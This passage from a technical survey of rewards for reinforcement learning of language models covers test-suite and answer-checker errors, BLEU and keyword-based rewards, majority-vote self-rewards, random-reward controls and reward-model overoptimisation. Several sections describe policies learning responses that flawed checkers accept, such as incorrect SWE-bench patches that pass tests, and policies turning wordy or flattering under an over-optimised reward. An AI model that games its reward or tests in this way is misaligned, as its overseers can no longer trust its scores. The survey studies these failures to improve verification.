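- **HumanEval**, a set of Python problems from OpenAI. When researchers expanded its tests 80-fold, models' success rates fell by up to 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts each model had.
- **MBPP**, a set of short Python tasks. The original tests accepted 15.3% of one set of programs that an expanded suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, so the expanded suite had errors too.
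- **SWE-bench Verified**, a set of real software issues that a model must fix. An automated attacker found a patch that was known to be incorrect but passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, or 18.4% with a single attempt.

The last figure measures how many tasks have an exploitable gap, not how often a policy would write such a patch during training.

Existing test suites mostly err by accepting wrong programs, while answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. But tests can also reject correct programs, depending on who writes them. When a language model wrote new tests to close the gaps in SWE-bench Verified, 61.9% of them rejected the correct patch.

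### Checking format and length

A format check tests only the structure of a response. It is commonly used on tool calls, which the policy generates to make another program do something, such as send an email. The policy writes each call in JSON, a text format made of named fields. Ray tested increasingly strict checkers on 500 faulty tool calls.

| Checks applied (each row adds one) | Faulty calls accepted |
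|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 87% |
| The tool name is right | 75% |
| The values are right | 37% |
| There are no extra fields | 25% |
| No field appears twice | 12% |
| The response contains only the JSON | 0% |

The exact percentages depend on which faults Ray included. Still, the first row shows that a format check alone covers little, since an email to the wrong person can have all the required fields. The set contained no correct calls, so the experiment doesn't show whether the strictest version would reject good ones.

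A length check counts tokens and lowers the reward of responses that exceed a limit. Training also cuts responses off at a hard limit, which was 3,072 tokens in Cai's experiments. If the policy reaches this limit before writing its final answer, an answer checker has nothing to extract and gives 0, even if the reasoning was sound. Gupta and Joshi cite work that found that penalties for such truncated responses act like noise in the reward.

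### How random errors weaken the training signal

Two rates describe a checker's errors. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the checker rewards. The false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. If errors strike at random within each of these groups, then

average reward of a correct response = 1 − false-negative rate

average reward of a wrong response = false-positive rate

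The gap between the two is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, correct responses receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. The gap between these averages, J, is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. Algorithms that subtract the group's mean reward learn from this gap, so the errors reduce the average training signal to 70% of what a perfect checker would give. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero wrong responses earn more on average than correct ones.

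GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which errors change. The table gives the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong responses as a share of the gap without errors, calculated for large groups. Both checkers have the same J.

| Checker | J | Policy solves 5% of attempts | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 30% of correct responses | 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
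| Accepts 30% of wrong responses | 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

On hard prompts, false positives weaken the signal far more than false negatives do, because wrong responses are so common that they make up most of the rewarded ones. This may help explain the results of a code-generation experiment by Rad and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe. With J at 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. The low scores suggest that most of the problems were hard for that policy.

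### A rule and a language model on MATH-500

Cai's team counted the errors of two verifiers, a rule and a language model, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to the 500 problems of MATH-500. The rule rejected 52 correct responses and accepted no wrong ones. The language model rejected 81 correct responses and accepted 168 wrong ones, including one that consisted mostly of empty answer boxes.

Cai and colleagues report that the rule wrongly rejected 10.4% of all 500 responses, while the language model wrongly rejected 16.2% and wrongly accepted 33.6%. Putting these percentages into the formula would give J = 0.90 for the rule and J = 0.50 for the language model. Both values are too high, because J is calculated from separate error rates for correct and wrong responses. The language model accepted 168 wrong responses, so at most 332 were correct. If both verifiers judged the same responses, the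 rule rejected at least 16% of the correct ones, and its J is at most 0.84. The language model's J is at most 0.04, however the 500 responses divide into correct and wrong. If half were correct, J would be 0.79 for the rule and almost zero for the language model.

According to the paper's description, the language model received the problem and the solution but not the known answer. This is one likely reason for its poor result, since having the known answer makes the task easier.

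Cai's team also trained four policies with different rewards. In the "appeals" versions, the small model from *TinyV* rechecked a random tenth of the responses that the rule rejected. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | Rule | Language model | Rule with appeals | Appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
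| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The rule's reward worked better than the language model's for every policy. Three of the four policies still improved with the language model's reward, which is unexpected with a J near zero. The language model's errors may not have been random, or it may have judged answers to the training problems more accurately than answers to MATH-500.

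Appeals alone lowered the score for three of the four policies, although *TinyV* reports gains from the same small model. The difference may come from rechecking only a tenth of the rejections. Two identical correct answers could then receive different rewards if the small model rechecked only one of them.

The correction in the last column uses the appeals to estimate the false-negative rate. If that rate is 20%, each accepted response gets a weight of +0.2 and each rejected one −0.8. A correct response then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, while a wrong one has a negative average weight. Training therefore shifts probability from wrong responses to correct ones. These weights replace GRPO's advantages because GRPO's normalisation, which subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, would cancel the correction. The corrected runs beat the plain rule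 by 1.4 to 2.4 points, but some of that gain could come from dropping the normalisation rather than from using the estimated error rate.

### Flipping rewards on purpose

Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for randomly chosen questions to test how much error a policy can tolerate. Every correct response to a chosen question got the reward for a wrong one, and vice versa. Flipping 40% of questions gives J = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2.

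| Policy | Questions flipped | J | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 1 | 75.85% on MATH-500 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 0.2 | 72.02% on MATH-500 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 0 | No learning |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 0.4 | Collapse |

Qwen2.5-7B started at 4.82%, so it made nearly all its usual progress with 40% of questions flipped. That fits the theory, in which a small positive J only slows learning. The result should be read with some caution, because even completely random rewards have raised a related Qwen model's score on MATH-500. But Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing when half the questions were flipped, which suggests the reward did supply useful information here.

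The Llama result contradicts the theory because J was higher but training still collapsed. Cai's team also saw Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fall from 73.9% to 43.9% after training with simulated checker errors. Training with error-free rewards did not change the score.

J also doesn't measure how errors are distributed. Plesner and colleagues flipped the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups (all the responses to one prompt) and stayed within 2 points of the error-free result. Flipping the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered the result by 3.0 to 4.7 points, even though J was higher. The reason may be how GRPO calculates advantages. If all eight responses to a prompt are wrong, flipping the whole group gives eight equal rewards and no update, whereas flipping one response's reward gives that wrong response an advantage of +2.65.

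The effect of random errors also depends on the training setup. El Mansouri and colleagues fixed the length of training, added a KL penalty and removed the usual limit on each update, and found that random errors caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. Restoring the limit in a short test recovered about 6 points.

Real checkers make systematic errors. A checker that rejects 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2 will do so every time, and a policy can learn to write fractions instead. It can also learn to write wrong responses that the checker accepts, which is more dangerous. The training reward won't reveal this, because a wrong response that passes gets the same reward as a correct one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect such errors. They add separate audits of correctness and use the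 results to correct the policy updates. Rejected responses are easier to investigate, since a second checker can search them for correct answers.

### What a correct verdict leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate answer checker doesn't check how the policy reached its answer. A policy asked to simplify 49/98 might cross out the two nines, get 4/8 and answer 1/2. The method is invalid, but the response gets full reward because the answer is right, and GRPO reinforces the crossing-out along with every other step. Training on other problems will discourage the habit, since crossing out the nines in 19/98 gives 1/8, which is wrong. This correction is weaker when bad reasoning often leads to the right answer, as with yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time.

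Gupta and Joshi point out that whether a checker should accept a correct final answer reached through invalid reasoning depends on the designer's goal. Accepting it is a false positive if the goal is valid reasoning, but not if the goal is only a correct final answer.

Program tests give the same reward to two programs that return the same values, even if one is clear and the other is hard to maintain. Speed affects the reward only if a program exceeds the time limit, and security only if someone has written a test for it.

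Formal proof verification comes closest to checking the reasoning itself. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, verifies every step. But it checks the proof only against a formal statement, which someone has to translate from the original problem. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof can earn full reward for solving a different problem.

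## Scoring against a reference: text overlap, likelihood and majority vote

An answer checker works when the reference is short and definite, such as a number. For a request like "Explain why the Roman Republic fell", someone can write a good answer in advance, but other good answers will usually be worded differently. A program can still measure how much wording a response shares with the reference and use that overlap as the reward.

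Two other rewards suit short answers. One is the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer. The other treats the policy's own most common answer as the reference, so it needs no stored answer.

### How BLEU measures overlap

BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) dates from 2002 and is a widely used measure of machine translation. It compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

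BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the response's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word runs that do, and so on up to four. A word counts only as often as it occurs in the reference, so repeating it beyond that adds no matches. BP is a brevity penalty, equal to 1 if the response is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the response's length and r is the reference's length.

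Take the reference "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level", which has nine words.

| Response | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water boils at 100 degrees at sea level | 8/8 | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Water boils at 50 degrees Celsius at sea level | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| The boiling point is 100 degrees Celsius | 3/7 | 2/6 | 1/5 | 0/4 | 0.75 | 0 |

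Getting the temperature wrong lowers the score about as much as leaving out the unit. The third response is correct but scores zero because it shares no four-word run with the reference. Developers can smooth the counts to avoid such zeros. They can also supply several references, so that a run counts if it occurs in any of them.

### Agreement with people's choices

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a measure as crude as BLEU could replace a reward model. They took 889 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses and pick the better one. They used BLEU to score each response against references written by language models, and counted a pair as agreement if the user's preferred response scored higher.

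| Scorer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| The longer response wins | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% or 75.6% |

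The paper puts the larger reward model at 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the account of the experiment. The second figure seems more likely to be correct, since it appears beside the smaller model's figure, but it could be the misprint. BLEU therefore trails the larger model by 1.4 or 3.4 points. Either gap is small, since with 889 pairs each percentage has a margin of error of about three points.

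The two reward models that BLEU came close to are from the first Skywork generation, and later reward models have clearly outperformed them. The larger one did worse than chance on RM-Bench's hard pairs.

The table also shows that BLEU's agreement with people depends heavily on the source of the reference. With references from a very small model, BLEU did worse than picking the longer response. Gemini is a strong model, but its references were about 4.5 times as long as the responses, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. BLEU's agreement with people fell as the difference in length grew. Chang and colleagues suspect that the many unmatched n-grams outweigh the few that distinguish the two responses.

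BLEU can pick the right response for good reasons. One prompt asked for the world's population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The better response scored 0.18 and the other 0.10, partly because the better one shared the reference's two language headings and the figure 6.1 (billion). But on a larger set of about 18,000 pairs, BLEU did poorly in mathematics and reasoning, probably because people can write the same expression in many ways.

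### Training a policy on BLEU

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They took 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from the open Tülu 3 dataset and used its responses as references. People wrote about 45% of these references, and language models wrote the rest. The team kept the 5,000 prompts on which the untrained policy's responses had the lowest BLEU scores.

For comparison, they also trained the same policies either with GRPO and the 8-billion-parameter reward model or with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the policy to reproduce each reference token by token. The table gives averages over four benchmarks of general requests, with a language model as the judge.

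| Policy | Before training | Fine-tuning, one pass | Fine-tuning, as many updates as GRPO | BLEU | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

As a reward, BLEU came within 1.3 points of the reward model on the largest Qwen policy, fell 2.4 points short on the smaller one and was slightly ahead on Llama. But supervised fine-tuning with the same number of updates beat BLEU on both Qwen policies and tied with it on Llama. Both methods used the same references, so these benchmarks don't show that reinforcement learning made better use of the references than supervised fine-tuning did.

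Other results favour BLEU somewhat. When a program checked claims against web searches, the BLEU-trained 7-billion-parameter policy was more accurate than the two policies it was compared with on two of three question sets. Two annotators also compared 120 of its responses with those of the policy trained on the reward model. One judged the BLEU policy's response at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. These shares include ties, and the second annotator preferred the reward model's policy in the remaining 47.5%. Both annotators were co-authors, but they did not know which policy had written each response.

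Speech models provide a clearer case for using BLEU as a reward instead of training a model to copy the references. Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, trained IBM models that take in speech and write text, and tuned the settings for both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. On questions about recordings, the 2-billion-parameter model's BLEU score rose from 27.7 to 40.9 with supervised fine-tuning and to 44.9 with GRPO. On translation of English speech into German, fine-tuning lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 32.5 to 31.6, while GRPO raised it to 35.1. GRPO training diverged here without the KL penalty.

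In these experiments, GRPO with BLEU as the reward won on the other measures as well as on BLEU, where a policy trained on BLEU is expected to do well. The experiments also used ROUGE and METEOR, two other overlap measures, as rewards. Each reward produced the best score on its own measure, usually with lower scores on others. Using METEOR as the reward instead of BLEU raised the METEOR score by 1.8 points and lowered the BLEU score by 7.2. All the tests compared responses with references, so they don't show which policy people would prefer.

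In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, human raters favoured policies trained with PrefBERT, a learned scorer, over policies trained with traditional measures. PrefBERT's reward is model-based because it comes from a separate network rather than from word matching.

### Keywords in order, with style checks

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, kept the reference but stopped counting every word in it. Their method, RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards), uses a language model only before training, to prepare checks that a program can run. For each prompt, GPT-4o-mini does three things:

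1. It lists the key points that a good answer must cover.
2. It picks keywords of one or two words from the reference for each key point. These make up about 15% of the reference on average.
3. It writes three to six small Python functions that test style, such as length, number of paragraphs or use of headings, and gives each a weight. The weights add up to 1.

During training, the program lists the keywords in the response in the order they occur, including repeats, and does the same for the reference. It then finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of keywords that occurs in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score for a key point is the length of this subsequence divided by the length of the longer list.

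Suppose the prompt asks how blood passes through the heart. The reference has the keywords right atrium, right ventricle, lungs, left atrium and left ventricle, in that order. A response that puts the lungs before the right ventricle has four keywords in the right order, so it scores 4/5 = 0.8. A response that gives the correct list twice has ten keywords, of which five match, so it scores 0.5.

The content reward is the average over key points, and the final reward is the average of content and style. If the heart response, with a content reward of 0.8, passes style checks with a total weight of 0.7, its final reward is (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75. When there are several references (the team used three), each key point gets its best score across them. The reward is model-free because no model scores the responses during training, although a model wrote the checks.

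Dividing by the longer list was essential. In one variant, Jiang and colleagues rewarded the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in the response. The policy learned to write extremely long responses that covered as many keywords as possible, and its average score on five benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8. The average was 18.1 without the content reward and 28.3 without the style checks.

The choice of keywords mattered less. Random words from the reference, excluding common ones such as "the", gave 27.0. The method still can't detect a false statement that uses the right keywords, and it penalises a response that lists the causes of a war in a different but equally sensible order.

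### Six rewards compared

Jiang and colleagues also ran one of the few comparisons of many kinds of reward under the same conditions. They tested each reward using GRPO on the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the results over three runs. The rubric judge was GPT-4o-mini, which marked each response against a checklist. The reward model was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
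|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 prompts | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Policy's probability of the reference | 27.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| Rubric judge | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 100,000 prompts | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| Keywords and style checks | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

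Four of the five benchmarks in these averages use percentages, but MT-Bench rates responses from 1 to 10, so it hardly affects the average. Multiplying its scores by ten doesn't change the order of the 3-billion-parameter results, with the reward model at 41.9 and RLVRR at 44.8.

On the Qwen policies, at least 70% of RLVRR's lead over the reward model comes from two benchmarks, IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether a response obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit. RLVRR's style checks reward similar properties. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole responses, the lead on Qwen is only 0.8 to 1.6 points, though on Llama it is 4.2 points on AlpacaEval 2. The results support RLVRR as a competitive alternative to a reward model, but they are weaker evidence that it produces better responses in general.

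### Why BLEU did worse in this comparison

BLEU nearly matched the reward model in Chang's experiments but did much worse than it in Jiang's. The choice of benchmarks can't fully explain the difference, because both teams tested Qwen2.5-7B on the first version of Arena-Hard with the same judge and opponent.

| | Chang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 5,000 with the lowest initial BLEU scores, out of 50,000 | 10,000 drawn at random |
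| References | Existing dataset, about 45% written by people | GPT-4o-mini |
| Reward model | Skywork, first generation | Skywork, second generation |
| Arena-Hard, trained on BLEU | 29.3 | 44.1 |
| Arena-Hard, trained on the reward model | 29.8 | 53.5 |

Data selection is the best-supported explanation. Chang's team trained the 7-billion-parameter policy with BLEU as the reward on four sets of 1,000 prompts. The hardest prompts gave an average score of 45.3, random ones 40.7, medium ones 38.8 and the easiest 33.4. The easiest prompts therefore left the policy below its untrained score of 34.3, although the paper states that BLEU helped in every setup. Training with the reward model was much less sensitive to the choice of hard prompts, and gave about the same results whether BLEU or the reward model had selected them. Random prompts may therefore have put BLEU at a disadvantage in Jiang's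 comparison.

The references may have mattered too. When Chang's team replaced the dataset's references with references from a single model, the average fell from 45.3 to between 41.2 and 42.9 for four of the models, and to 34.6 for Gemini. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens and the policy could write at most 512, which probably made them poor targets. No one tested GPT-4o-mini this way, so its effect is unknown.

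The newer reward model could explain part of the gap by raising the standard BLEU had to meet, but it can't explain why BLEU also did worse than supervised fine-tuning with the same prompts and references. The learning rates and length limits differed as well. How much each factor contributed is unknown, and finding out would require changing one at a time, for instance by using BLEU with the hardest prompts in Jiang's setup.

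### The policy's probability of the reference answer

Overlap measures compare two texts. VeriFree and RLPR instead use the policy to measure how well its reasoning leads to a known answer:

1. The policy writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. The program removes that answer and puts the reference answer in its place.
3. The policy computes the probability of each token in the reference answer, given the prompt and the reasoning.
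4. The program combines these probabilities into the reward.

VeriFree multiplies the probabilities to get the chance that the policy would write exactly the reference answer after this reasoning. As Gupta and Joshi note, this equals the average reward from an exact-match checker if there is only one correct way to write the answer. Suppose that after some reasoning the policy has a 30% chance of writing 12, the correct answer. An exact-match checker would give a reward of 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time.

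Using the probability of the correct answer as the reward also helps on hard problems. If that probability is 2% after one line of reasoning and 0.1% after another, an exact-match checker will usually return 0 for both, which gives GRPO no training signal. The probability-based reward is still higher for the first line of reasoning.

RLPR takes the mean of the token probabilities. If the policy gives four tokens of a five-token reference a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.01, perhaps because it would have used a synonym there, the product is 0.007 and the mean is 0.72. The mean penalizes differences in wording less, but it would penalize the unlikely token just as little if that token carried the meaning, such as "not".

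According to Gupta and Joshi, RLPR's reward separates correct from incorrect responses well on general questions. When people judge correctness, its AUC is about 0.90, compared with 0.69 for a model-based verifier and 0.61 for a rule. AUC is the chance that a random correct response scores higher than a random incorrect one. Probability rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases. If the reference is 1/2 and the reasoning leads to 0.5, the policy may give 1/2 a low probability. Adding equivalent answers to VeriFree helped only slightly. Gupta and Joshi also caution that results for the same method vary between papers, depending on how each paper grades the final answers.

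Jiang and colleagues point out that researchers had tested these methods on answers of about ten words. In their own tests, which used much longer references, RLPR outperformed BLEU but beat supervised fine-tuning on the same data by only 0.2 to 0.8 points. A long text has many good alternatives at almost every word, so the probability of one version may be a poor measure of the response's quality.

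### A majority vote as the reference

When the correct answer to a problem is unknown, the policy's own answers can provide a reference. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the policy answers a problem many times, a program takes the most common answer as the reference, and every response with that answer gets a reward of 1. The method relies on the policy's correct answers agreeing with each other, while its mistakes tend to differ.

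Gupta and Joshi report that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from 12.9 to 40.2. At the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The rewards were more accurate because most wrong answers don't match a wrong majority and so correctly receive 0.

The second figure makes the reward look better than it is. Suppose the correct answer is 6 and the policy's eight answers are 15, 15, 3, 7, 8, 11, 20 and 24. The majority answer is 15, so the two responses with 15 receive 1 and the other six receive 0. All eight are wrong, so 75% of the rewards are correct. But GRPO gives the two responses with 15 an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, so the only answer it reinforces is wrong.

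Repeating this can make a common mistake universal. The reward is highest when all the answers agree, whether or not they are correct, and nothing in the method pulls the policy back from a wrong consensus. Gupta and Joshi describe the results of longer training:

- In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising.
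- In another, the share of correct responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose.
- A study of rewards that policies generate for themselves found that all of them eventually led to collapse on full training sets, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

The damage can start before the average score drops. In one study, three models stopped solving 21.6% of the problems after training and began solving only 0.7% that they had missed before, yet their average accuracy stayed flat or rose. This can happen if a model becomes more consistent on problems it already solves fairly often but loses its rare correct answers to harder ones.

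The gains and the collapses mostly come from different settings. TTRL gained from training on a small set of test problems, where the policy may improve just by giving its most common answer more reliably. On a large set, training continues long after this stops helping.

A small amount of outside checking can prevent much of the damage. One method accepts the majority answer only if the proof language Lean can verify it. This worked about as well as training on true answers, with one model averaging 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for true answers. In another study, obtaining correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems deliberately rather than at random.

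### Random rewards as a control

Researchers can test how much of a gain comes from the reward's content by training the same policy with random rewards. With GRPO, a random reward gives correct and wrong responses the same advantage on average, so it shouldn't teach the policy which are better. Yet in an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards.

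The effect doesn't extend to most other settings. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems. On general requests, Chang and colleagues found no meaningful gain for Qwen2.5-7B and a loss for the 3-billion-parameter version. In Jiang's comparison, random rewards added about one point to the scores of the untrained Qwen policies and lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, from 40.9 to 12.7.

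Researchers disagree about the cause of the gains on mathematics. One possible cause is GRPO's limit on how far an update can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before the algorithm stops pushing it up. A token at 0.9 can rise freely because its upper limit, 1.08, is above 1, but the algorithm stops pushing it down once it reaches 0.72. Random updates could therefore strengthen whatever the policy already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, this includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which may help it on mathematics.

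A second explanation is contamination, where the model has already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training might then bring out memorised answers, whatever the reward. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the first explanation. It argues that the update limit has too small an effect to provide a learning signal. Under random rewards, it argues, the limit mainly changes the policy's entropy, or how widely it spreads probability over possible tokens. Gupta and Joshi summarise the paper's alternative explanation as model strength, since gains also appeared in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* also argues that Qwen2.5-Math had not been trained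 on the data used in its experiments, but acknowledges that the model's developers had reported possible contamination from the MATH dataset.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) puts more weight on the prompt and the starting model. It reports training an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In another test, two starting models were trained on the same responses and random rewards, and one changed more than the other. On this account, the prompt brings out useful behaviour that the model already has, and some of the random updates happen to reinforce it.

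These explanations can all be partly true. The experiments don't yet show how much each one contributes, because they differ in their prompts, models and update limits. BLEU training had a similar side effect in Chang's 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy, which began 51.6% of its responses with "Certainly!" although fewer than 1% of the references contained the word. The team suspects that GRPO amplified a latent tendency of the model.

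In Jiang's comparison, even BLEU beat random rewards by 12.8 and 19.0 points on the untrained Qwen policies, so the references clearly supplied useful information. TTRL's gain on AIME 2024 is harder to interpret because it comes from the same Qwen2.5-Math model and from a benchmark that Gupta and Joshi also list as contaminated for that model.

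## How each kind of reward holds up as the policy changes

Developers measure a scorer's accuracy on a fixed set of responses, but the policy's responses change during training. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether they score highly because they are good or because the scorer overrates them. Suppose true quality and the scorer's errors are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average, and the other point is error.

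Training also leads the policy to responses unlike any in the test set. Razin and colleagues note that during policy training, a reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other responses may be misleading. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without known answers and caught 68% of the wrong solutions from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. Those were different models, but a verifier could similarly miss a larger share of a single policy's wrong solutions as that policy improves during training.

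### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy trains against an imperfect reward model for too long. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and optimised a policy against each proxy using PPO or best-of-N sampling.

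The proxy's score went on rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, two formulas fit the gold reward:

best-of-N: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, picking the best of 10 responses gives a gold reward of 0.83, and the best of 150 gives 1.00, but the best of 60,000 gives 0.66. Halving β would double the height of the peak. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to N = 60,000.

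Larger proxy reward models and more preference data reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from training but didn't overoptimise more, and its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early, since it didn't raise the gold reward at any given KL divergence from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend heavily on their training settings.

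Independent errors like those in the bell-curve example can't explain the fall. They make the proxy overstate each gain, but the gold reward would still rise whenever the proxy's score did. The fall must have another cause, such as errors that grow on unfamiliar responses.

Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length didn't remove the decline in judged quality and may have made it worse.

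Later work has looked for better ways to predict the turning point. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards, arguing that averages miss disagreements among the highest-scoring responses, which influence training most. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao's team varied the amount of preference data but didn't find a law for its effect. Developers therefore still lack an established formula for how far a policy can safely move when its reward model is trained on a given number of preference pairs.

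Process reward models, which are closely related to scalar reward models, score each step of a solution. Gupta and Joshi report that when one team trained a policy against such a model with GRPO, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared after it rephrased the policy's responses, so the reward had depended on wording as well as reasoning. In another study, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when a process reward model supplied the reward for whole responses.

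Overoptimisation can also be hard to detect from a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes policies that become wordy, flattering or rigid without any measurable reward hacking.

### Rules and model-based verifiers under the same conditions

*Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rule-based verifiers with language models that check a mathematical response against a known answer. The study first tested the verifiers on fixed responses, then used them as rewards for the same policy.

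The fixed test had 8,000 responses to problems from four training datasets. GPT-4o labeled whether each response matched the known answer, and two people who checked 200 of these labels agreed with nearly all of them. On responses from a strong reasoning model, three widely used rule-based checkers had a precision of about 99% or more, so almost every response they accepted was correct. Their recall, the share of correct responses they accepted, was lower. The worst of the three had 86%, which is the paper's headline figure, and the other two averaged 92% and 93%.

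A rule can become a worse reward as the policy improves, even if the policy never exploits it. The recall of rule-based checkers, meaning the share of correct answers they accept, fell as the models writing the responses got stronger, partly because only strong models solved the problems with complicated answers. One checker rejected 45° when the known answer was π/4 radians. On a dataset that also covered subjects such as physics and finance, recall dropped to between 35% and 58%.

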